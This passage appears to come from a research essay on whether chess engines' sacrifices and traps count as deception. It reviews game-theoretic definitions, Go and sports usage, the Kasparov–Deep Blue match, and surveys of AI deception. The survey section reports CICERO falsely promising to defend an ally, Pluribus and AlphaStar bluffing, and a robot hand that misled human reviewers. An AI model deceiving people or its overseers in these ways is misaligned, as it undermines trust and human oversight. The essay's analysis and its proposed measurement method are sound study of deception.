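Regret measures the listener's loss against what the listener would have done without the message. This works for Sam and Luca because the house stays the same whatever Sam says about it. A chess move changes the position, so Black can't reply to 5.Nxe5 as though White had not played it. The nearest equivalent is to compare Black's reply in the new position with the reply Black's earlier beliefs would have led to. If Black had assumed all along that the knight could not move without losing the queen, both replies are 5...Bxd1 and regret is zero. By this measure, the trap counts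 as deceptive only if the move changed Black's mind about this, as on Tarsney's definition.

One could instead compare the reply with the best one available. In the Shilling Gambit, with the same illustrative scores, White's score falls by 2 after taking the pawn and would have risen by 0.5 after leaving it, so the loss is 2.5. But this measures only the size of White's mistake, and White could make an equally large one that Black did nothing to encourage. To measure the trap's contribution, one would have to subtract what White would have lost through mistakes after Black's other moves. After 3...Nf6, White leaves the pawn alone and loses nothing, so the whole 2.5 is attributed to the trap.

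That figure is the difference between the move's value against the modelled opponent and its value against perfect play. It measures how much the move gains from the opponent's mistake, but it doesn't show why the engine chose the move.

Measuring beliefs avoids the problem with strong moves. If Black understands the move that wins a pawn, Black's beliefs are no less accurate than before, and belief misalignment is zero. In the earlier example, 3...Nd4 lowers White's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 50% to 30%. The true chance is 100%, so the error in White's estimate grows from 0.5 to 0.7, and the move's belief misalignment is 0.2.

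The standard here is the truth rather than what White would believe after more thought, so making a trap harder to see through does not make it less deceptive. But someone has to know the truth to apply this standard, so it can't be used for beliefs about the game value of most chess positions.

For losses in a zero-sum game, economists have a more natural baseline, the payoff a player could have guaranteed by playing well. If both players are rational, neither can push the other below it, so there is no point in deception. Ettinger and Jehiel show that this changes when some players reason coarsely. In the full version of their two-round game, Row can expect 70/9, or about 7.8, if both players are rational. A rational Row player who first imitates a coarse one gets 12. To do this, Row chooses a first-round move that yields 5 instead of 5.5, and gains many times that difference in the second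 round.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, apply the same idea to bargaining and connect it to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character and overlook the situation. In their later experiment, senders who told the truth until the key moment and then lied had a higher expected payoff than senders using the other observed strategies.

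### Strategies that could be announced

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, by Saba Ahmadi, Avrim Blum, Dimitar Chakarov and Melissa Dutz, uses a related baseline. It defines play as non-deceptive if the player follows a fixed, publicly known strategy, which may include choosing at random with known probabilities. The deception bonus is how much higher a player's payoff against a particular opponent can be than what the best such strategy would earn if the opponent responded to it optimally.

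In one of their examples, Row chooses a or b and Column simultaneously chooses a, b or c. The table gives Row's payoff.

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row plays b | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Column gets the opposite amount after a or b, and a tiny positive amount after c. Column therefore tries to match Row, and c is a safe choice when Row is unpredictable.

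Row's best announced strategy is to choose a or b by tossing a coin. Column then plays c, and Row gets 0. If Row noticeably favored either action, Column would match it and Row would lose.

Now suppose Column assumes Row's past choices are a guide to the next one. In each round, Column plays whatever would have done best against all of Row's earlier choices, and takes the leftmost column if there is a tie. Row alternates, starting with b.

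| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Column plays | a | b | c | b | c | b |
| Row's payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After round 1, Column has seen only b and tries to match it, but Row plays a. After round 2, Column has seen each action once and plays the safe action, c. After round 3, Column has seen b twice and a once, so Column plays b and loses again. This pattern continues, and over 100 rounds Row earns 1 in the first round and 1 in each of the 50 even-numbered rounds, for a total of 51. The announced strategy earns 0, so the deception bonus is 51.

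The size of the bonus depends on the game. It is zero if one action is best for Column whatever Row does, and Ahmadi and colleagues give another game in which it has no upper limit. They also averaged the bonus over sets of 500 randomly generated games. The average was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where both players could benefit from the same outcome, and in zero-sum games it grew with the number of actions.

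Finding the best way to exploit even this simple opponent can be extremely hard. In one game where Row has five actions, Row needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before Column makes the choice Row is waiting for.

By this standard, a poker player who bluffs at a fixed, announced rate does not deceive anyone, although Sobel counts such bluffs as deceptive. Ahmadi and colleagues treat randomness as unpredictability rather than deception. They also state that minimax-optimal play is not deceptive, so a minimax engine that calculates correctly does not deceive Black by playing 5.Nxe5.

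However, if the same rule were applied to exact game values, it would excuse far more than sound sacrifices. It would excuse every move Leela makes to try to save a lost game when playing without its queen. It would also excuse every trap that leaves the game's value unchanged, including 3...Nd4 if best play leads to a draw with or without that move.

The benchmark is also hard to apply to chess. In the repeated game, Column's rule lets it eventually learn the best response to a fixed strategy, which removes the bonus. A chess player may know an opponent's strategy and still be unable to work out the best response. Stockfish's code is public, and people still fall for its sacrifices. A minimax engine can follow a fixed, public strategy and get much more than its guaranteed score whenever Black takes the queen. Its play is non-deceptive by definition, even though its payoff includes what looks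 like a deception bonus.

We can reduce this gap by requiring an announcement that the opponent can use. Suppose White plays 5.Nxe5 and adds, "If you take my queen, I will check on f7 and mate you with the other knight." Black takes the knight instead, and White is still a pawn ahead. If Black plays 3...Nd4 and announces 4...Qg5, White leaves the pawn alone, and Black would have done better with 3...Nf6. The announcement therefore distinguishes a sound sacrifice, which can still work once announced, from bait. This test gives the same answer as adding the strongest reply to an engine's opponent model, and we can also apply it to a human player whose reasons nobody can inspect.

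### A shallow model and a shallow search

Column loses to Row's alternating moves despite having seen every move, knowing every payoff and correctly working out which action would have done best so far. Column's mistake is assuming that Row's next choice resembles a random draw from the earlier ones. More calculation based on that assumption would not help, but a player who noticed the pattern would win every round.

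Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) study a more elaborate version of this weakness in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. They rank players by how deeply each one models other minds. The lowest player reacts to events without modelling anyone. The next assumes that opponents are of that lowest kind, and the one above assumes that opponents are of the second kind. No player can correctly interpret an opponent who models minds more deeply than they do, because the player never considers the right explanation.

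One of their test games has 12 rounds. In each, a sender proposes how to divide one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer who starts low and offers more after a rejection. Since rejecting low offers leads to higher ones only if the sender is a bargainer, a receiver who thinks the sender is random accepts every offer.

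A sender who models the receiver can exploit how the receiver interprets offers by opening with a fairly generous one. A simple bargainer would rarely open that way, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts the offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

Alon and colleagues still describe deception as deliberate, but they turn intention into conditions on beliefs and payoffs. The deceiver's strategy must give it at least as high a payoff as any other, and the victim must consider a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one and be unable to detect the deception. The victim must also get a lower payoff than it would have with a model deep enough to see through the deceiver. Alon and colleagues also call this difference regret, but here a negative number means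 harm in both the text and the formula.

These conditions cover some ordinary behavior. Alon and colleagues count it as deception when the receiver turns down a simple bargainer's low offers to get better ones, although many people would call that haggling.

They then give the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without understanding what. The receiver compares the sender's behavior with simulations of each kind of sender it knows about. One check compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, to test whether it is as irregular as expected. The other compares the receiver's total earnings with the simulated totals. If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects everything from then on, which hurts both players.

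The deceiver knows about the checks and has to make more varied and more generous offers to pass them. In the examples Alon and colleagues report, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. But the checks also often rejected senders whose offers really were random. The chance of this error stayed below one half with the loosest settings and came close to certainty with the strictest.

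*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 text, describes deceivers as preying on their victims' "limited computational resources". The 2026 text changes this to "limited modelling capacity", which is more accurate. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and plans ahead. More time would not correct its conclusion, because the true explanation is missing from its list of possible explanations.

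In Légal's line, Black could avoid the mate by searching a little further, even without knowing anything about White. A player who understood White's character very well might still take the queen. The experiments with alternating moves and random-looking offers are therefore evidence about exploiting a player's wrong model of their opponent, and we can't assume that the results carry over to players who search too little.

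The remedies also differ. Alon and colleagues test a zero-sum game in which only Row knows which of two payoff tables applies. A player who detects an opponent outside its model switches to the minimax strategy, which stops the exploitation. This works because the game is small enough for anyone to compute that strategy. A suspicious chess player can also decide to assume the strongest reply, but the player was exploitable because they couldn't find that reply.

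Suspicion can still help a chess player indirectly. A player who declines a pawn only because a strong opponent left it unguarded acts much like the receiver, who rejects offers that fit no sender it knows. The player runs the same risk of a false alarm, because strong players sometimes blunder and leave a pawn that is safe to take.

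## What people mean when they call an engine's move deceptive

Players were calling moves tricks and swindles long before researchers defined deception, and they seldom explain what they mean. Someone who calls a move deceptive may be claiming that the position is not what it seems, that the move invites a mistake, that the player wanted to fool someone, or that the player was dishonest. When a minimax engine makes a sound sacrifice, some of these claims can be true and others false.

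### Positions that look like something else

In *How To Trick Your Opponent*, the grandmaster who writes as Gserper says that beating an opponent always means tricking them somehow, and he borrows a film's description of magic as "focused deception". In one of his examples, a chess hustler in the Soviet Union would interrupt two players and show them a position on a pocket set in which Black had an extra rook. The players recognized the Saavedra position, a famous endgame that White wins, and bet on White. They lost because the white king and the black rook had switched sides of the board, and White doesn't win that version.

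The stranger told the truth when he said that Black could not lose. He misrepresented only his own knowledge, by pretending he had never heard of the Saavedra position. The position could mislead people without his help, since anyone who reached it in an ordinary game might mistake it for the famous one.

Computer scientists use "deceptive" similarly in optimization, the search for the best solution among many. They call a problem deceptive if the features that usually go with good scores lead away from the best solution. The term became common in the 1980s through work on genetic algorithms, programs that combine and alter the best solutions found so far.

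Suppose each solution is a string of five binary digits. The string 11111 scores 5, and any other string scores 4 minus its number of ones, so 00000 scores 4 and 01111 scores 0. Strings that begin with 0 score 2 on average, while strings that begin with 1 average 1.375. The averages are the same for the other four positions. A program that favors digits with good average scores will therefore tend toward 00000 and miss 11111.

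Nobody is deceiving the program when a scoring rule misleads it. Researchers often invent such problems to test their algorithms, but the rule would be just as misleading if it came up by chance in an engineering project. Anderson and colleagues' deceptive games are similar, except that the definition of these games refers to a designer.

Writers sometimes use the language of deception to describe engines' sacrifices. In *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish in the King's Indian Defense, Simagin variation*, Jerry describes a championship game in which Leela set a "deep trap" that left Stockfish a pawn ahead but effectively a rook behind, so counting the pieces gave the wrong idea of who was winning.

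A chess column in The Spectator reports that in April 2025 Leela gave up its queen against Stockfish to build a fortress, a position the opponent cannot break into. People can easily see that White's queen and rooks have no way in, but Stockfish could not, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The fortress did not depend on Stockfish making a mistake. The Spectator Australia's *Game changer* (2019) calls AlphaZero's style aggressive and sacrificial, and compares it to Kasparov's. These descriptions of its play imply nothing about what its opponents believe.

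A minimax engine's sound sacrifice can be deceptive in this sense. After 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line, White seems to be giving the queen away, but only to a player who stops calculating at the capture. Whether the position is deceptive therefore depends on the player as well as the board.

### Moves that invite a mistake

Go players use the Japanese word hamete for a trick play. Go Magic's *Hamete* defines it as a deceptive move that lures the opponent into a predictable but inferior reply, and traces the word to a verb for falling into a trap or being deceived. The Chinese name includes the character for cheating someone. Trick plays usually occur in joseki, the standard corner sequences.

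Players disagree about whether a trick play has to be a bad move. One contributor to the forum thread *Cheating, but not really cheating* defines it as a bad move that the opponent is more likely to answer with a worse move than with the correct punishment. Another asks about a trick play that loses only 0.4 points if the opponent answers correctly. If a wrong answer gained the player 10 points, the move would gain points on average whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeded 0.4/10.4, or about 4%. The first contributor's definition would require a chance above 50%.

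A contributor to *What constitutes "trick play" and why is it considered bad?* describes a play whose obvious reply is bad and whose correct reply is more complicated. This description doesn't require the play to lose anything against the correct reply, so it could include a sound move. Macfadyen (1983), in *Yose Corner*, notes that players use the term loosely, and presents an endgame trick that loses nothing against the best defence. He adds that the victims often don't notice they have been swindled, whereas a chess player who falls for Légal's mate finds out two moves later.

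Chess writers have praised traps of this kind too. The annotator Pollock, whom Winter quotes, wrote in 1892 that a trap is good play if the trapper "loseth neither bait nor tackle". Players tend to use "swindle" for more desperate measures. In a letter to Winter, Jonathan Hinton describes trying one in a 1991 speed game. He gave a rook check that should have lost quickly to a king move, but White took the rook at once, and Hinton drew by perpetual check, an endless series of checks.

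Sometimes the label depends on a disputed evaluation. Arthur Bisguier and Andrew Soltis called a move that Frank Marshall played against Atkins in 1903 an ingenious attempt at a swindle, and wrote that Atkins had held a considerable advantage. Hugh Myers objected that Atkins had at best a possible draw, which was hard to find. If Myers was right, the "swindle" may have been a sound move.

An engine that plays 5.Nxe5 on its merits invites Black to take the queen only in the sense that it makes a tempting mistake available. It doesn't choose the move to tempt Black. People also speak of traps that nobody set. In the last game of his 1997 match against the IBM computer Deep Blue, Kasparov played 7...h6, which The Independent described as "a known trap". Deep Blue answered with a knight sacrifice and won in 19 moves, but Kasparov had walked into the trap himself by forgetting to play another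 move first.

In the thread *trick moves* (2011), one Go player objects that using trick plays in an even game means underestimating the opponent, which goes against the spirit of the game. Another replies that if the opponent knows the answer, the trick hurts the player who tried it. The objection applies to players who rely on an opponent's weakness, so it doesn't apply to a minimax engine.

### What Kasparov believed about Deep Blue

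In the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov was close to winning when Deep Blue played 44...Rd1, a rook move with no apparent point. Deep Blue's team resigned after his reply, according to the game scores in *Man vs Machine*. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been considering a move that would prolong the game, but a bug made it switch to a random one at the last second.

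The statistician Nate Silver popularized the theory that Kasparov took this move as a sign of very deep calculation. In Silver's version, as summarized by Collins (2017) in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov thought the machine had foreseen mate 20 or more moves away and was trying to delay it. In the version told on the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity, he decided the machine was trying to tempt him into a long losing line.

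Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the story ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. According to Collins, Kasparov's book says he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable play computers make in lost positions.

Greengard says that Kasparov's confidence broke in the second game. Kasparov expected Deep Blue to play like other computers, so he set a trap that they usually fell for. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, explains that White could win two pawns with 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6, but 38...e4 would then activate Black's pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns on b5 and put its bishop on e4, which stopped Black's pawn from advancing. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote at the time that most programs would have gone for the pawns without hesitation.

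Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster had chosen Deep Blue's move. He and others accused IBM of cheating, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. If a person had secretly chosen the move, IBM would have deceived Kasparov on almost any definition, by misrepresenting who was playing. But Albert Silver found that the leading engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's move, so choosing it didn't require a person. One of them, Komodo 8, also gave White a strong advantage after 36.Qb6, if White followed it with the same bishop move.

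Kasparov resigned after 45.Ra6, and friends told him the next morning that he could have drawn. Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square the turn before, so Kasparov could have played 45...Qe3 and aimed for perpetual check, even if White took his bishop. Greengard and Collins both say that he did not look for a draw because he assumed the computer would have seen it.

Kasparov could have corrected his belief that the position was lost by analysing it further. The belief that Nate Silver attributes to him after the first game was about the machine. Analysing the board might have shown him that the rook move was bad, but he would have needed access to the program or its records to find out whether a bug or a deep plan had caused it.

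In the second game, Kasparov seems to have missed a draw because he trusted Deep Blue's calculations and did not search for one. Finding it would have shown him that the program could overlook a draw. Nobody at IBM appears to have intended him to overestimate the program or misjudge the position, so this is not deception under the traditional definition. If the engineers had added strange moves to make Deep Blue seem inscrutable, they would have been planting false evidence about the program, even though Kasparov could see every move.

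### Deceiving within the rules

The bait Kasparov offered was within the rules, but the cheating he accused IBM of would have broken them. In 1973, the philosopher of sport Kathleen Pearson distinguished strategic deception, such as a feint, which is part of the game, from definitional deception, which breaks the agreement to play that game. In *I shall feint*, Holt (2026) uses this distinction to argue that feints can make a sport more beautiful, while cheating generally makes it uglier.

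Definitional deception can occur in chess without anyone misjudging a position. Winter quotes a report on the 1922 Belgian championship in which Boruchowitz lost to Koltanowski by 1.f3 e5 2.g4 Qh4#, the shortest possible checkmate. The reporter, a friend of Koltanowski's rival Colle, thought Boruchowitz had lost on purpose. If so, both players understood the position, and they deceived only people who assumed both were trying to win.

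Winter also quotes a witness who saw Edward Lasker show Emanuel Lasker, the former world champion, an "interesting" endgame. Emanuel analysed it thoroughly but never learned that it came from one of Edward's own unfinished tournament games. Edward later described asking stronger players about unfinished games as "just plain cheating". Emanuel's excellent analysis did not protect him from being misled about where the position came from.

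Pearson's distinction treats permitted tricks as a kind of deception, so a legal trap can still be deceptive. But most chess traps differ from feints. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (2024) describes deceptive movements as those that fake, hide or delay information about what the body is about to do. For example, a hockey player who leans left before going right gives a false sign of the next movement. Légal's sacrifice doesn't do this, because the move is complete and the threat is already on the board. Showalter's correspondence move, which suggested a fear he did not have, was closer to a feint.

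Pearson's distinction leaves some behavior hard to classify. Holt discusses Leslie Howe's work on gamesmanship, which includes unsettling an opponent without breaking any rules. Howe considers strong gamesmanship wrong, but weak gamesmanship acceptable and often part of skilful play. Holt suggests adding a middle category for uncertain cases, and Fairhurst's despairing face might belong there.

Pfleegor and Rosenberg also find Pearson's two categories too few and offer a fuller taxonomy based on the structure of sporting skills and the attitude with which players accept a game's rules. They count an act as deception only if the player intends to deceive, even though some accidental acts mislead opponents. By that standard, a minimax engine's sound sacrifice isn't even strategic deception. An engine that chooses moves as bait could qualify if we count its use of an opponent model as intention.

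There appears to be no study of whether players or the public consider traps and feints to be deception. Claims about ordinary usage therefore rest on what people happen to write, and much of that comes from enthusiasts who may use "trick" as a compliment.

### Which games surveys of AI deception include

Chess and Go are missing from the game examples in a 2023 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, *AI Deception*, which shares its title with Chen and colleagues' later survey. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Their examples include these games:

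| System | Game | What it did | What the other side could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Poker | Bet heavily without the best hand | Its cards |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Sent forces to an area it did not plan to attack | Its plans and much of the map |
| CICERO | Diplomacy | Promised to defend a player it had arranged to attack | Its private agreement with a third player |

Under the rules of poker and StarCraft II, players can see only part of the game. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the map and every army, but players negotiate privately and write their moves in secret. CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea and then told England that it would defend England there. Players who can talk can therefore deceive each other even when they can all see the board.

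Players in all three games also have to guess what an opponent is planning. In chess, a player who could calculate perfectly would not need to guess, because the best reply is still best whatever the opponent has in mind. Real players can't calculate perfectly, so they guess, which is why Showalter's move could work.

Park and colleagues say that deception is especially likely when developers train a system to win games with a social element, but they don't rule it out in chess. Their definition does not require hidden information or a literal goal of causing false beliefs. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between a camera and a ball, which made human reviewers think it had grasped the ball. They call this deception even though the system was not aware of the reviewers.

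If that counts as deception, an engine that plays 3...Nd4 to exploit a predicted mistake seems to count too. A minimax engine is a less clear case, because it chooses its moves without regard to any false beliefs its sacrifices cause. In an appendix, Park and colleagues put more weight on whether false beliefs are systematically related to the outcome a system promotes, so the minimax engine could still count as deceptive.

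Chen and colleagues' *AI Deception* (2025) notes that work on formal verification, which checks systems mathematically, often links deception to partial observability. It also lists social-deduction interactions among the ways to expose a model's hidden strategies. In social-deduction games, some players have secret roles and must lie about them to win. These games are a sensible place to look for lies, but they cannot show how a model would treat an opponent who sees everything but calculates badly.

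How researchers apply the label "deceptive" also affects comparisons between systems. If they count every sound move that leads an opponent into error as deceptive, a stronger chess engine will usually seem more deceptive. But they will miss engines that choose worse moves specifically to exploit mistakes if they leave out chess altogether.

### Using open games as a comparison

A researcher studying language models might use poker to measure deception and chess as a deception-free comparison. This works if deception means misrepresenting something hidden and the models can only make legal moves. If they can also send messages, a model can lie about its plans or claim that a losing capture is safe. Even without messages, the comparison fails if deception includes intentionally causing a false belief, because a model can offer a piece as bait to make its opponent think that capturing it is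 safe.

Researchers can avoid choosing a definition in advance by recording different events separately:

| Event | How to identify it |
|---|---|
| False statement | Compare the model's messages with the board and with whatever it privately concluded or planned |
| Bait | Find moves that score clearly below the best one but do better if the opponent gives the tempting reply |
| Sound move followed by a mistake | Find moves that score as well as any other and after which the opponent goes wrong |

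Suppose two models each play 1,000 moves. Model A makes 30 baits and no false statements, and its opponents make mistakes after 120 of its sound moves. Model B makes no baits and 12 false statements, and its opponents make mistakes after 138 of its sound moves. Counting all of these as "deceptive events" gives 150 for each model. Under a definition that requires a lie, only Model B is deceptive, although Model A relies more on baits.

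These counts do not show why a model made a move. Language models also blunder, and a blunder that tempts the opponent looks the same as a bait. To separate the two, researchers could give the model the same positions twice, telling it once that the opponent is a beginner and once that the opponent always finds the best reply. Suppose it makes 60 apparent baits per 1,000 moves against the supposed beginner and 45 against the supposed perfect player. The 45 are probably mostly blunders, and the additional 15 suggest that the model sometimes relies on the opponent making a mistake.

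The same comparison can reveal traps that don't worsen the model's position, if the model chooses the trickier of two equally good moves only when it predicts that its opponent is a beginner. A minimax engine would choose the same move whether or not its opponent was a beginner.
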